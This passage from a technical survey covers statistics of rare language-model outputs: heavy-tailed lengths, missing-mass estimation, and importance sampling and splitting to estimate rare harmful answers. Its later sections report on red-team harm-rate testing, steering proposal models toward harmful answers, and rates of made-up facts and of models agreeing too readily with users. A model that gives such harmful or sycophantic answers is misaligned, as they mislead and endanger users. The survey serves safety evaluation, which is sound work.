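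The time a model takes to write an answer can have a heavier tail than the answer's length, because the model rereads stored data about all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Feng and colleagues model the time needed to write L tokens as cL + dL², with c and d positive. If lengths follow a power law with exponent α, the time follows a power law with exponent α/2 wherever the squared term dominates. In their measurements on one model, a million-token answer took 1.8 times as long as it would have by straight-line extrapolation from 131,000 tokens. This implies that the squared term equals the linear one only at around a million tokens, well beyond the 128,000 that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5 allow per request. Feng and colleagues got such long answers by blocking the end token, so their results don't measure how often long answers occur.

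These figures are all for single answers. An AI agent may call a model many times during one task, and the total length of the run is then the sum of the lengths of those answers. If the number of calls is fixed and their lengths are independent with the same power-law tail, the total has the same tail exponent. A very large total then most likely comes from one very long answer.

### Probabilities of whole texts

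Natural language has a different kind of heavy tail. People constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. As with success rates, much of the weight is on values close to zero, because each of these sentences is extremely improbable but together they carry much of the total probability. However many sentences we collect in practice, there is still a real chance that the next one will be new.

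A language model has to divide probability among all these sentences, most of which it has never seen. It is difficult to check how well it does so, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, solved this problem by making artificial languages. They trained a GPT-2-medium model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output distribution as the language to be learned, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence in it. They then trained new models on a million sentences drawn from this language, and tested them on 500,000 more. For each test sentence, they calculated

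error = ln(probability under the new model) − ln(true probability)

The new models gave the test sentences too little probability. Some underestimation was inevitable, because any imperfect model underestimates, on average, the log probability of sentences drawn from the true distribution. The more informative finding is that the underestimation was worse for rarer sentences. One model learned almost exactly the right probabilities for its training sentences, whether common or rare, but still underestimated the probabilities of new ones.

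LeBrun and colleagues also found that some of the missing probability had gone to ill-formed sentences, which the researchers had made by corrupting normal ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. These models were tiny by today's standards, so the errors of current models may be very different in size. Still, the experiment shows that a model can assign too little probability to one part of its tail and too much to another.

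In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) had four open models complete up to 30,000 prompts each. Zhou used one of the four, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to score every completion by its average negative log-probability per token, so that more surprising text scored higher. Zhou then fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to these scores. This is the curve that extreme value theory predicts for values above a high threshold. The fit failed a standard test for all four models at thresholds marking the top 5%, 3% and 1% of scores. Earlier, Dorman and colleagues had found that a bell curve did not describe the log-probabilities of their story model. Neither result shows whether current models give rare sentences the right probability.

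### Comparing the tails

A heavy tail in one quantity does not imply a heavy tail in another. If a model answers every question with a single word, its output lengths do not vary, but the number of attempts it needs to answer correctly can still follow a power law across questions. Conversely, if a model has the same chance of solving every problem on each attempt, the number of attempts it needs is light-tailed, however much its answers vary in length.

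There is less evidence for the remaining quantities. Zhou found that toxicity scores looked heavy-tailed on a scale from 0 to 1 but light-tailed after conversion to log-odds. For harm probabilities across prompts, the main method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assumes an exponential tail on a transformed scale. Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory to forecast the worst prompt in a deployment. Across training runs, Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of results rather than a long tail.

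None of these studies establishes a heavy tail for capability in general. Each one measures a particular score for particular models and prompts.

| Quantity | What varies | Side of the tail | Evidence for a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to first success | Problems or harmful requests | Many attempts | Strong on several benchmarks up to about 10,000 attempts, with exceptions |
| Output length | Repeated answers, or different questions | Long answers | Moderate; researchers tested rival shapes, but the far tail is uncertain |
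| Text probability | Possible texts | Low probability | Strong that rare sentences carry much of the total in natural language; no agreed shape for model outputs |
| Harm probability across prompts | Prompts | High probability | Weak; forecasts assume a tail shape, and a probability cannot exceed 1 |
| Output quality | Completions of different prompts | High scores | Evidence against it for toxicity, after rescaling |
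| Results across training runs | Random seeds | No clear tail | None; the results formed two clusters |

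## Why can a sample not show the shape of the tail beyond it?

All the evidence so far comes from finite samples, and the outputs that matter most are often too rare to appear in them. If 10,000 draws contain no harmful answer, the probability of a harmful answer per draw could be zero, one in a million, or even one in 5,000.

### What a clean test can rule out

If an event has probability p on each of n independent draws, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n draws without the event, we can rule out any probability above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a complication that has not yet occurred may still be a real risk. *Sound Probabilistic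 Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers an exact two-sided interval for harmful outputs. After a clean test, its upper limit at 95% confidence is slightly higher, about 3.7/n, because half of the permitted 5% error is assigned to the lower limit, even though that limit is zero.

For some of the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 samples per request. For any one of these requests, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is 3/n, where n is the number of samples. Here that is 0.0003, so a million repetitions could still produce about 300 harmful answers. A bound that must hold for all 313 requests at once is weaker, because each separate bound can fail up to 5% of the time. Dividing the 5% equally among the requests raises the bound to about 8.7/n.

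A test of n draws in which the event never occurs is weak evidence about probabilities far below 1/n. If the true probability is one in a million, 10,000 draws contain no event 99% of the time, so the result is almost as likely as it would be if the event were impossible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a theorem to this effect: for a fixed number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a result with no harmful outputs is not informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. Both the theorem and the 3/n bound assume approximately independent trials, but *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model's outputs are not always independent.

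Measuring a small probability takes many more draws than showing that it is below some limit. If an event has probability p, n draws will contain np events on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 events, or 100/p draws. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 100 million draws from a single prompt, and getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many. Methods that make the event more common and then correct for the change can need far fewer draws.

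### Estimating the chance of something new

Testers can only count events that they have thought to look for. The missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes that have not appeared in a sample, also includes the ones nobody has thought of. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking codes at Bletchley Park, and Good published their method in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good-Turing estimator uses the outcomes that appeared exactly once:

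estimated missing mass = (number of outcomes seen exactly once) / n

Suppose we sort 10,000 answers to one question into groups by meaning, and 200 of the groups contain a single answer. The estimated chance that the next answer has a new meaning is 200/10,000, or 2%. If the answers were long and we compared exact strings instead, nearly every answer would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups answers by meaning to measure how uncertain a model is.

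To see why the estimator works, remove one draw from the sample and check whether its outcome appears among the other n − 1. It is new to them only if it appeared exactly once in the full sample. The share of such draws therefore estimates how often a draw is new after n − 1 others. In symbols, an outcome with probability p(x) appears exactly once with probability n · p(x) · (1 − p(x))^(n−1), so

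expected estimate = Σ p(x) (1 − p(x))^(n−1) = expected missing mass after n − 1 draws

This holds for every distribution, as long as the draws are independent. But an estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ,

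|missing mass − estimate| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.05. That is accurate enough if the missing mass is 0.3, but if the missing mass is 0.0001, the guarantee allows an estimate 500 times too high. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of that smaller mass would take about 260 billion draws. Actual errors are often smaller than the guarantee, because it covers even the worst distribution. For rare events, however, the relative error matters, and no estimator can control it for every distribution.

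### Two distributions, one sample

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can learn the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample, to within a small relative error on every distribution. For every estimator, there is a distribution on which the ratio of the estimate to the true value does not converge in probability to 1 as the sample grows.

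The proof uses distributions in which outcome 1 has probability 1/2 and the remaining outcomes come in pairs, with total probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. In each pair, one outcome gets a quarter of the pair's probability and the other gets three quarters, but whether the first or second outcome gets the larger share can vary from pair to pair. Suppose two such distributions, A and B, agree on every pair before one with total probability q. The first outcome of that pair has probability q/4 under A and 3q/4 under B.

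Suppose that a sample contains every outcome up to and including the first of that pair, and nothing later. The missing mass is the probability of the pair's other outcome plus that of all later pairs, which also add up to q:

- under A, ¾q + q = 1.75q
- under B, ¼q + q = 1.25q

The two missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5, but any estimator gives the same answer for both because the sample is the same. Even the best single estimate is off by a sixth of the true value in either case. In a sample of 6,656 draws, for example, q could be about 0.0005, with missing masses of about 0.00085 and 0.00061.

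The argument also requires that such a sample can occur under both distributions. Mossel and Ohannessian generate two samples together so that each follows its own distribution but the two sometimes coincide. If the sample size doubles from one pair to the next, the chance of two identical samples of the required kind never falls below 0.0002. At each of these sizes, the estimator must therefore be off by at least a sixth, with probability at least 0.0001, under A or under B. We choose whichever order makes it fail, double the sample size, and repeat for the next pair. Continuing forever gives a single distribution for which the estimator's error does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

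A failure rate of 0.0001 is tiny, but Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest one possible. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof that better shows how large the errors can be. The proof assumes that the unknown distribution is itself drawn at random, using a standard method called a Dirichlet process. With its parameter set to 1, the missing mass after n draws has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.025/n and 3.7/n, whatever the sample looks like. The upper end is almost 150 times the lower end, and a larger sample does not reduce that ratio.

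For scores that vary continuously, the equivalent of the missing mass is the chance that the next draw exceeds the highest score so far. Over repeated samples, this chance averages 1/(n + 1) and is below about 3/n in 95% of samples, whatever the shape of the tail. It also varies from sample to sample over the same 150-fold range. To estimate it more closely, we would have to know whether the current record is unusually high or low for a sample of that size, which depends on the shape of the tail. Mossel and Ohannessian sketch a proof that no estimator can do this for every continuous distribution. They start from an exponential tail and shift probability between neighbouring stretches of it. Even if we knew the exact chance of a new record, we would still not know how far it would exceed the old one.

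### Heavy tails are easier to predict

Heavy tails make rare events more common, but they can also make it easier to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the outcomes not in the sample. The Good-Turing estimator relies on outcomes seen exactly once, and heavy tails produce many of these. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a theorem by Ben-Hamou and colleagues that the estimator's relative error goes to zero whenever the expected number of such outcomes grows without limit as the sample grows.

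The table compares a geometric distribution, whose outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with a power law in which the probability of outcome j is proportional to 1/j².

| Distribution | Draws | Outcomes seen exactly once, on average | Average missing mass | Typical relative error of Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 10,000 | 1.4 | 1 in 7,000 | about 120% |
| Geometric | 1 million | 1.4 | 1 in 700,000 | about 120% |
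| Power law | 10,000 | 69 | 1 in 145 | about 15% |
| Power law | 1 million | 690 | 1 in 1,450 | about 5% |

At 10,000 draws, the missing mass is almost 50 times larger under the power law than under the geometric distribution, but the estimate of it is about eight times more accurate. Under the geometric distribution, extra draws do not improve the estimate, because it always depends on one or two outcomes.

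Even under a power law, the estimate can improve slowly as the sample grows. Suppose the probability of the jth most common outcome falls as j^(−1/r), with r between 0 and 1. Ayed and colleagues showed that the relative error of the Good-Turing estimator then falls as n^(−r/2), where n is the number of draws, and that no other estimator has a faster rate for every such power law. In the table r is 0.5, so reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many draws.

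Light tails become predictable too if we know their mathematical form. Mossel and Ohannessian proved this for geometric distributions with an unknown rate of decline. The sample average gives the rate, which determines the entire tail. For the geometric distribution in the table, the chance of an outcome above 20 is about one in a million. This method estimates that chance to within about 14% from 10,000 draws. Plain counting would need roughly 50 million draws to be as precise.

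The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the tail keeps its form beyond the sample, whose highest value is typically 14 or 15. Suppose the true distribution is geometric up to 17 but has a different shape above that. Only one draw in 131,000 lands above 17, so 93% of samples of 10,000 contain no values from the part that differs. The chance of an outcome above 20 could then be as low as zero or as high as one in 131,000. Small tests miss the small, slowly falling term in the earlier pass@k example for the same reason. *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (2014) observes that statisticians usually cannot check reliably whether an unknown distribution belongs to the family they have chosen.

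Some tests can distinguish light tails from heavy ones with a finite sample, but they need assumptions too. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) defines a light-tailed distribution as one whose hazard rate never decreases. The hazard rate is the rate at which values stop at a given level among those that reach it. The number of draws the test needs depends on how smooth the distribution is and how heavy the alternative's tail is, and a sample cannot show either beyond its own range.

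### Why a log-normal can pass for a power law

Even within the range of a sample, different tails can look alike. On logarithmic axes, the density of a power law is a straight line. For a log-normal whose logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope at x is

slope = −1 − (ln x − μ) / σ²

Each tenfold increase in x changes this slope by only 2.3/σ², so a log-normal with a large σ is almost straight over a wide range. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) found that such a log-normal can look like a power law over a wide range of sample sizes. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) adds that the power law is a limiting case of a log-normal with its lower part cut off. Some log-normals are therefore arbitrarily close to a power law, so no sample can rule out every log-normal in favour of a power law.

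For example, the power law that best fits the top 1% of values from a log-normal with σ = 2 has a tail exponent of about 1.48. Levels in the table are multiples of the threshold where the fit begins.

| Level | Chance of exceeding it, log-normal | Chance of exceeding it, fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 4.6 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 950 |
| 16 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 6,100 |
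| 128 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 1,550 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 5 million |

In 10,000 draws, we would expect one value above level 16 under the log-normal and 1.6 under the power law, a difference easily obscured by random variation. The probabilities of exceeding level 1,550, however, differ by a factor of about 200.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a procedure for testing claims of this kind. They warn against judging by eye, since samples of 100 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential all looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Fitting a line to a histogram is also unreliable. On 10,000 simulated values with a true tail exponent of 1.5, line fits to histograms gave exponents as low as 0.19. For m values above a threshold t, the maximum likelihood estimate, also known as the Hill estimator, is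 much better:

estimated tail exponent = m / Σ ln(xᵢ / t)

The formula recovered the exponent of 1.5 almost exactly, but it gives an exponent for any data, whether or not they follow a power law. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) applied it to values simulated from a distribution with an exponential tail, and the result indicated a very heavy tail.

The estimated exponent also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes values that do not follow the power law. If it is too high, few values remain and the exponent's relative error, about 1/√m for m remaining values, is large. Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the fitted and observed distributions above it as similar as possible. In their simulations, this worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the threshold. Real data often have fewer. Only 66 of 591 bird species and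 580 of 19,447 US towns and cities were above the chosen thresholds.

Data from language models can be just as sparse. With 100 answers per prompt, a fit to the longest tenth uses ten points. In the pooled answer lengths that Jiao and colleagues studied, a slightly higher threshold roughly doubled the fitted exponent. A log-normal would also give a rising exponent, because its curve steepens further out. But two fits to so few answers can also differ by chance.

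Clauset and colleagues then apply two tests. The first simulates many data sets from the fitted power law, refits a power law to each, and calculates the share that match their own fit less well than the real data match theirs. They reject the power law if this share is 10% or less. With 100 values or fewer, the test typically did not reject the power law even when the data came from a log-normal or an exponential distribution. The second test compares how probable the data are under two fitted distributions, and is inconclusive if the difference could be due to chance.

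Clauset and colleagues tried the procedure on 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, including earthquakes, word frequencies and the sizes of cities. Seventeen were consistent with a power law. They could rule out the log-normal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, and they could rule out the power law there too. They concluded that no test was likely to tell the two curves apart without an extremely large data set. They added that the choice matters most when predicting rare events far out in the tail, where two curves that fit the data equally well can give enormously different forecasts.

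### How many theorems has a model not yet mentioned?

Researchers have also used the Good-Turing idea to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet produced. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical websites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They used these counts to estimate how many more theorems would appear if they requested 60 million names beyond the original 600,000.

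| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-4o produced fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its estimated total was higher because a larger share of its theorems appeared only a few times.

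The estimate assumes that each theorem appears at random at its own constant rate. If n₁ theorems appeared once, n₂ twice, and so on, an unbiased estimate of the number of new theorems in t times as many further draws is

t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

*UCS* (2026), which uses the same approach to choose examples for prompts, notes that this sum varies wildly when t is large. At t = 100, the value used for the table, one more theorem seen three times would change the estimate by a million. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version that keeps only the first 6, 8 or 10 terms and shrinks their weights. With six terms, the weights at t = 100 are about 5.8, −14.3, 19.0, −14.2, 5.7 and −0.9.

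The researchers checked the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the checks only went up to t = 3. They chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped growing much at around t = 80. However, the smoothed formula levels off for any data. With six terms, its weights approach 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1 as t grows, so the estimate has a finite limit even for a model that could keep naming new theorems forever. The levelling off is therefore not evidence that a model's list is nearly complete.

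The names are not fully independent draws either, since a model writing a list of 20 theorems tends to avoid repeating itself. The estimated totals also depend on the output distribution. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Li and colleagues point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it. GPT-4o's estimated lead of 125 theorems over GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to one prompt and one set of sampling settings, and depends on an extrapolation more than thirty times longer than any the researchers could check.

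## How are probabilities too small to sample estimated?

Plain sampling takes too many draws to measure a one-in-a-million output accurately. Extending a fitted curve takes far fewer draws, but the curve's shape beyond the sample is an assumption. Another option is to make the rare output common, count how often it appears, and correct for the change. This suits language models because anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely the model is to write a given text, even one it has never produced.

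### Counting in one model, correcting for another

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal model, a version of the original model that is likelier to produce the event. Each output y gets a weight, which is the ratio of its probability p(y) under the original model to its probability q(y) under the proposal model:

w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

The estimate from N draws adds up the weights of those in which the event occurs:

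estimated probability = (1/N) · (sum of w(y) over the draws where the event occurs)

An output that the proposal model produces 100 times as often as the original model does counts one hundredth as much, so the estimate is right on average. This holds as long as the proposal model gives some probability, however small, to every output through which the event can occur.

Suppose an event has probability 10⁻⁶ in the original model and 0.1 in the proposal model. Suppose also that the proposal model makes every output showing the event 100,000 times as likely. Each of these outputs then has a weight of 10⁻⁵. We expect about 100 of them in 1,000 draws, which gives an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁶. The count typically varies by about 10 between runs, so the error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million draws for the same accuracy.

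Real weights are rarely this even. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula that we can write as

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (r · N)

Here r is the event's probability in the proposal model, and D measures how uneven the weights are among outputs that show the event. D is the variance of those weights divided by the square of their average. In the example, r is 0.1 and D is zero, so the error is 9.5%. If the standard deviation of the weights were three times their average, D would be 9 and the error would rise to about 31%. Getting back to 9.5% would take 11 times as many draws.

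Weights tend to be uneven for long texts, because a text's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If one text's ratio is 5% higher than another's at each of 100 tokens, its weight is about 130 times larger. A perfect proposal model would produce only texts that show the event, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the event's probability, and a single draw would give the exact answer, but nobody can build this model without already knowing that probability.

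### The route that never appears

Most events can happen in several ways. For example, a harmful answer might be a list of instructions or a story that contains the same instructions. Suppose an event with probability 10⁻⁶ can happen in two ways, each with half of that probability. The proposal model produces the first in one draw out of 10, but the second in only one out of 100 million.

In 1,000 draws, we would see the first route about 100 times and almost certainly never see the second. Each output from the first route has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The weights we see are all equal, so the calculated error is still about 10% and nothing in the results suggests a problem.

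The estimate is still right on average because the second route does appear in about one run out of 100,000. Its outputs have a weight of 50, so in a run of 1,000 draws, a single one raises the estimate to about 0.05, which is 50,000 times too high. Averaged over all runs, these overestimates make up for the missing half. The true standard error is about 160 times the probability, but the standard error calculated from almost every run is 10%. In effect, the weights now have a heavy tail, which a sample can miss as easily as it could miss the original event.

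One precaution is to take a tenth of the draws from the original model, which limits every weight to 10 because the combined distribution gives each output at least a tenth of its original probability. This makes the worst overestimates less extreme, but 1,000 draws would still almost never include the second route. Yang and colleagues warn that similar weights across a sample do not prove that a proposal model covers all the routes. A more reliable test is to compare the estimate with a probability that is already known.

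### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Splitting does not require a proposal model. It needs a score that measures how close an output is to the event, and a series of rising thresholds t₁ to t_K, the last of which marks the event itself. An output can only exceed a threshold if it also exceeds all the lower ones, so

P(S ≥ t_K) = P(S ≥ t₁) × P(S ≥ t₂ given S ≥ t₁) × … × P(S ≥ t_K given S ≥ t_(K−1))

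where S is the score. Six steps with a probability of 10% each make a one-in-a-million event. The adaptive version of the method chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw 1,000 samples and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that the best 10% exceed it.
3. Discard the other 900, and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take it below the threshold. Accept the others by a rule that keeps the samples in their original proportions above the threshold.
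5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the event, then multiply the fractions that survived.

If the samples at each level were independent, six rounds would estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 19 million draws for the same precision. In practice, the estimate is less precise because copies of the same survivor stay alike unless step 4 changes them enough. Splitting can also miss a route if the outputs that lead to it score low at first and drop out in an early round.

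The score also has to reflect progress toward the event before it happens. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data. A score that only records whether the deletion happened is easy to define, but almost every run gets zero, and the score can't show which of those runs came closer. In theory, the ideal score is the probability that the event will happen given the text so far. Before the first token, this is the same probability we are trying to estimate. Calculating it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ continuations of just ten tokens.

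### Rare inputs to a deterministic model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on problems where the true probabilities were known. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial language model. The models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, mostly drawn independently from a source such as Python code, Spanish text or hexadecimal digits.

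For each model and each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs and recorded how often the model ranked each token highest. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to be much use.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. The first changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tended to raise the target's score. The second changed one token at a time in a long chain of edits, so it could also find tokens that raised the score only in combination. The first was more accurate on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

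Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target, which is sometimes impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton use the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that string's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

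They therefore also tried a method that does not require finding such an input. The model's last step takes a list of 512 numbers, called activations, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The method splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 real lists, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to contain a few instances of a one-in-a-billion event. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

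Wu and Hilton measured accuracy with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate x:

loss = p/x − ln(p/x) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and many of the estimates were zero, so the researchers adjusted each method's results with a fitted formula before scoring them. After this adjustment, both importance sampling methods beat the recombination method. But fitting the formula required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

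### Is it better to guess too high or too low?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the token, so their estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made the recombination method look worse than it was. With the fix, it was the strongest of the earlier methods, although it tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

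One method applies splitting to activations because, unlike text, they can be changed by tiny amounts. It ranks lists of activations by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. The method keeps 2,000 lists and the best 40% survive each round, so it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. Each list undergoes 900 small changes per round, so a single token requires about 40 million evaluations of the model's last step.

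Splitting still relies on assumptions about the tail. To decide which changes to accept, Parulekar and Liu estimate how common different activations are with a fitted distribution. They chose the heavy-tailed Student's t because a normal distribution typically gave about five times the loss in their tuning experiments. They also treated the coordinates as independent after rescaling them. They trace some of the method's worst underestimates to a mismatch in the tails. The method may also count activations that no actual text could produce.

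To score estimates of zero, they introduced a loss that stays finite:

loss = ∫ₚˣ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when x is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises overestimates relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalises an estimate ten times too high about as much as one ten times too low. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the loss that Wu and Hilton used, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

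The best method depends on α. At α = 1.5, splitting was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination did best because its errors were mostly on the safer side. Results also differed widely between inputs, which the averages don't show. For hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, splitting's loss was about four times that of recombination even at α = 1.5.

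Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that overestimates, while someone worried about false alarms may prefer splitting. But if a method overestimates more as events get rarer, it can also distort comparisons by making the rarest events look closer in frequency to the others than they are.

Both studies compared every estimate with a measured probability, down to 10⁻⁹. But an event that rare occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured value has a standard error of about 48%. This makes it hard to tell whether an estimate that differs from it by a factor of two is wrong. The tests also cover only single tokens and artificial inputs in tiny models.

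### Rare stories from one prompt

Dorman and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often their children's story model would write text that is hard to read. Rather than build a proposal model, they changed how often each story appeared, according to its readability score φ(y). Written for high scores, the new distribution is

q(y) = e^(λφ(y)) · p(y) / Z(λ)

where λ sets the strength of the bias and Z(λ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 1, a story that scores 10 points higher than another becomes about 22,000 times commoner relative to it.

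They could not sample from this distribution directly, so they used a chain of edits. At each step, they cut the current story at a random point and had the model write a new ending. They accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favours higher scores. After enough steps, the stories in the chain follow the biased distribution. They increased the bias in ten stages, so that each stage started from stories that were already fairly unusual. They repeated the process for low scores, and did the same for the log-probability of the stories.

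The weight p(y)/q(y) is Z(λ) · e^(−λφ(y)), which depends on y only through its score. The basic method therefore needs only the ability to continue a partial story, not access to the model's weights or token probabilities. The constants Z(λ) are unknown, but they can all be estimated together because stories from neighbouring stages have overlapping scores.

For each score, Dorman and colleagues compared the result with about 4.2 million direct draws, which used a similar number of tokens. The two methods agreed where both had data, and the biased samples also reached regions where direct sampling found nothing. But 4.2 million draws can measure a probability to within 10% only if it is above about 1 in 42,000, so the direct draws only check the less extreme part of the tail.

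Further out, the researchers could only check the estimates against each other. They compared results from the full chains with those from the first half of each stage, and in the far tail some estimates changed by almost their entire value. They concluded that these estimates could still change substantially but were probably right to within an order of magnitude. But if every chain had missed the same kind of story, neither this comparison nor the calculated error bars would reveal it.

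### Harmful answers from larger models

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, which is much closer to what safety testers want to know. Their plain samples for the 313 requests had already shown how much the five models differ.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
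|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of two models can depend on the number of draws per request. With few draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 draws it gave harmful answers to more.

For each target model, they prepared a family of proposal models that were more likely to answer harmfully, to varying degrees. Harmful answers remain rare if a proposal model is too close to the original, but the weights become very uneven if it is too different. To choose a model between these extremes, they drew answers from a random mixture of the proposal models and reweighted the harmful ones to match their probabilities under the original model. They then chose the proposal model that gave these weighted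 answers the highest probability. They made this choice using a tenth of the requests, then used the chosen model for all of them.

On average, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 plain draws with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 draws from the proposal model could measure how likely an event was when its probability was around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 plain draws would miss such an event 95% of the time. In a smaller test on ordinary questions, Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models made up facts or agreed too readily with the user. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

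The check becomes weak at 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 draws then contain only about one harmful answer. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent with any probability from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also excludes requests that produced no harmful answer, since their estimated probability was zero, and this makes it less reliable for rare answers. If a request's true probability is 10⁻⁵, 10,000 draws have about a 10% chance of including a harmful answer. When they do, the plain estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, and an accurate importance-sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low.

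Some of the reported probabilities are far smaller, such as the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to check by plain sampling. If the proposal model missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to give a harmful answer, the true probability could be much higher. This risk is greater because the estimates for every request used the same proposal model, and different requests may lead to harmful answers in different ways.

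### The same request in other words

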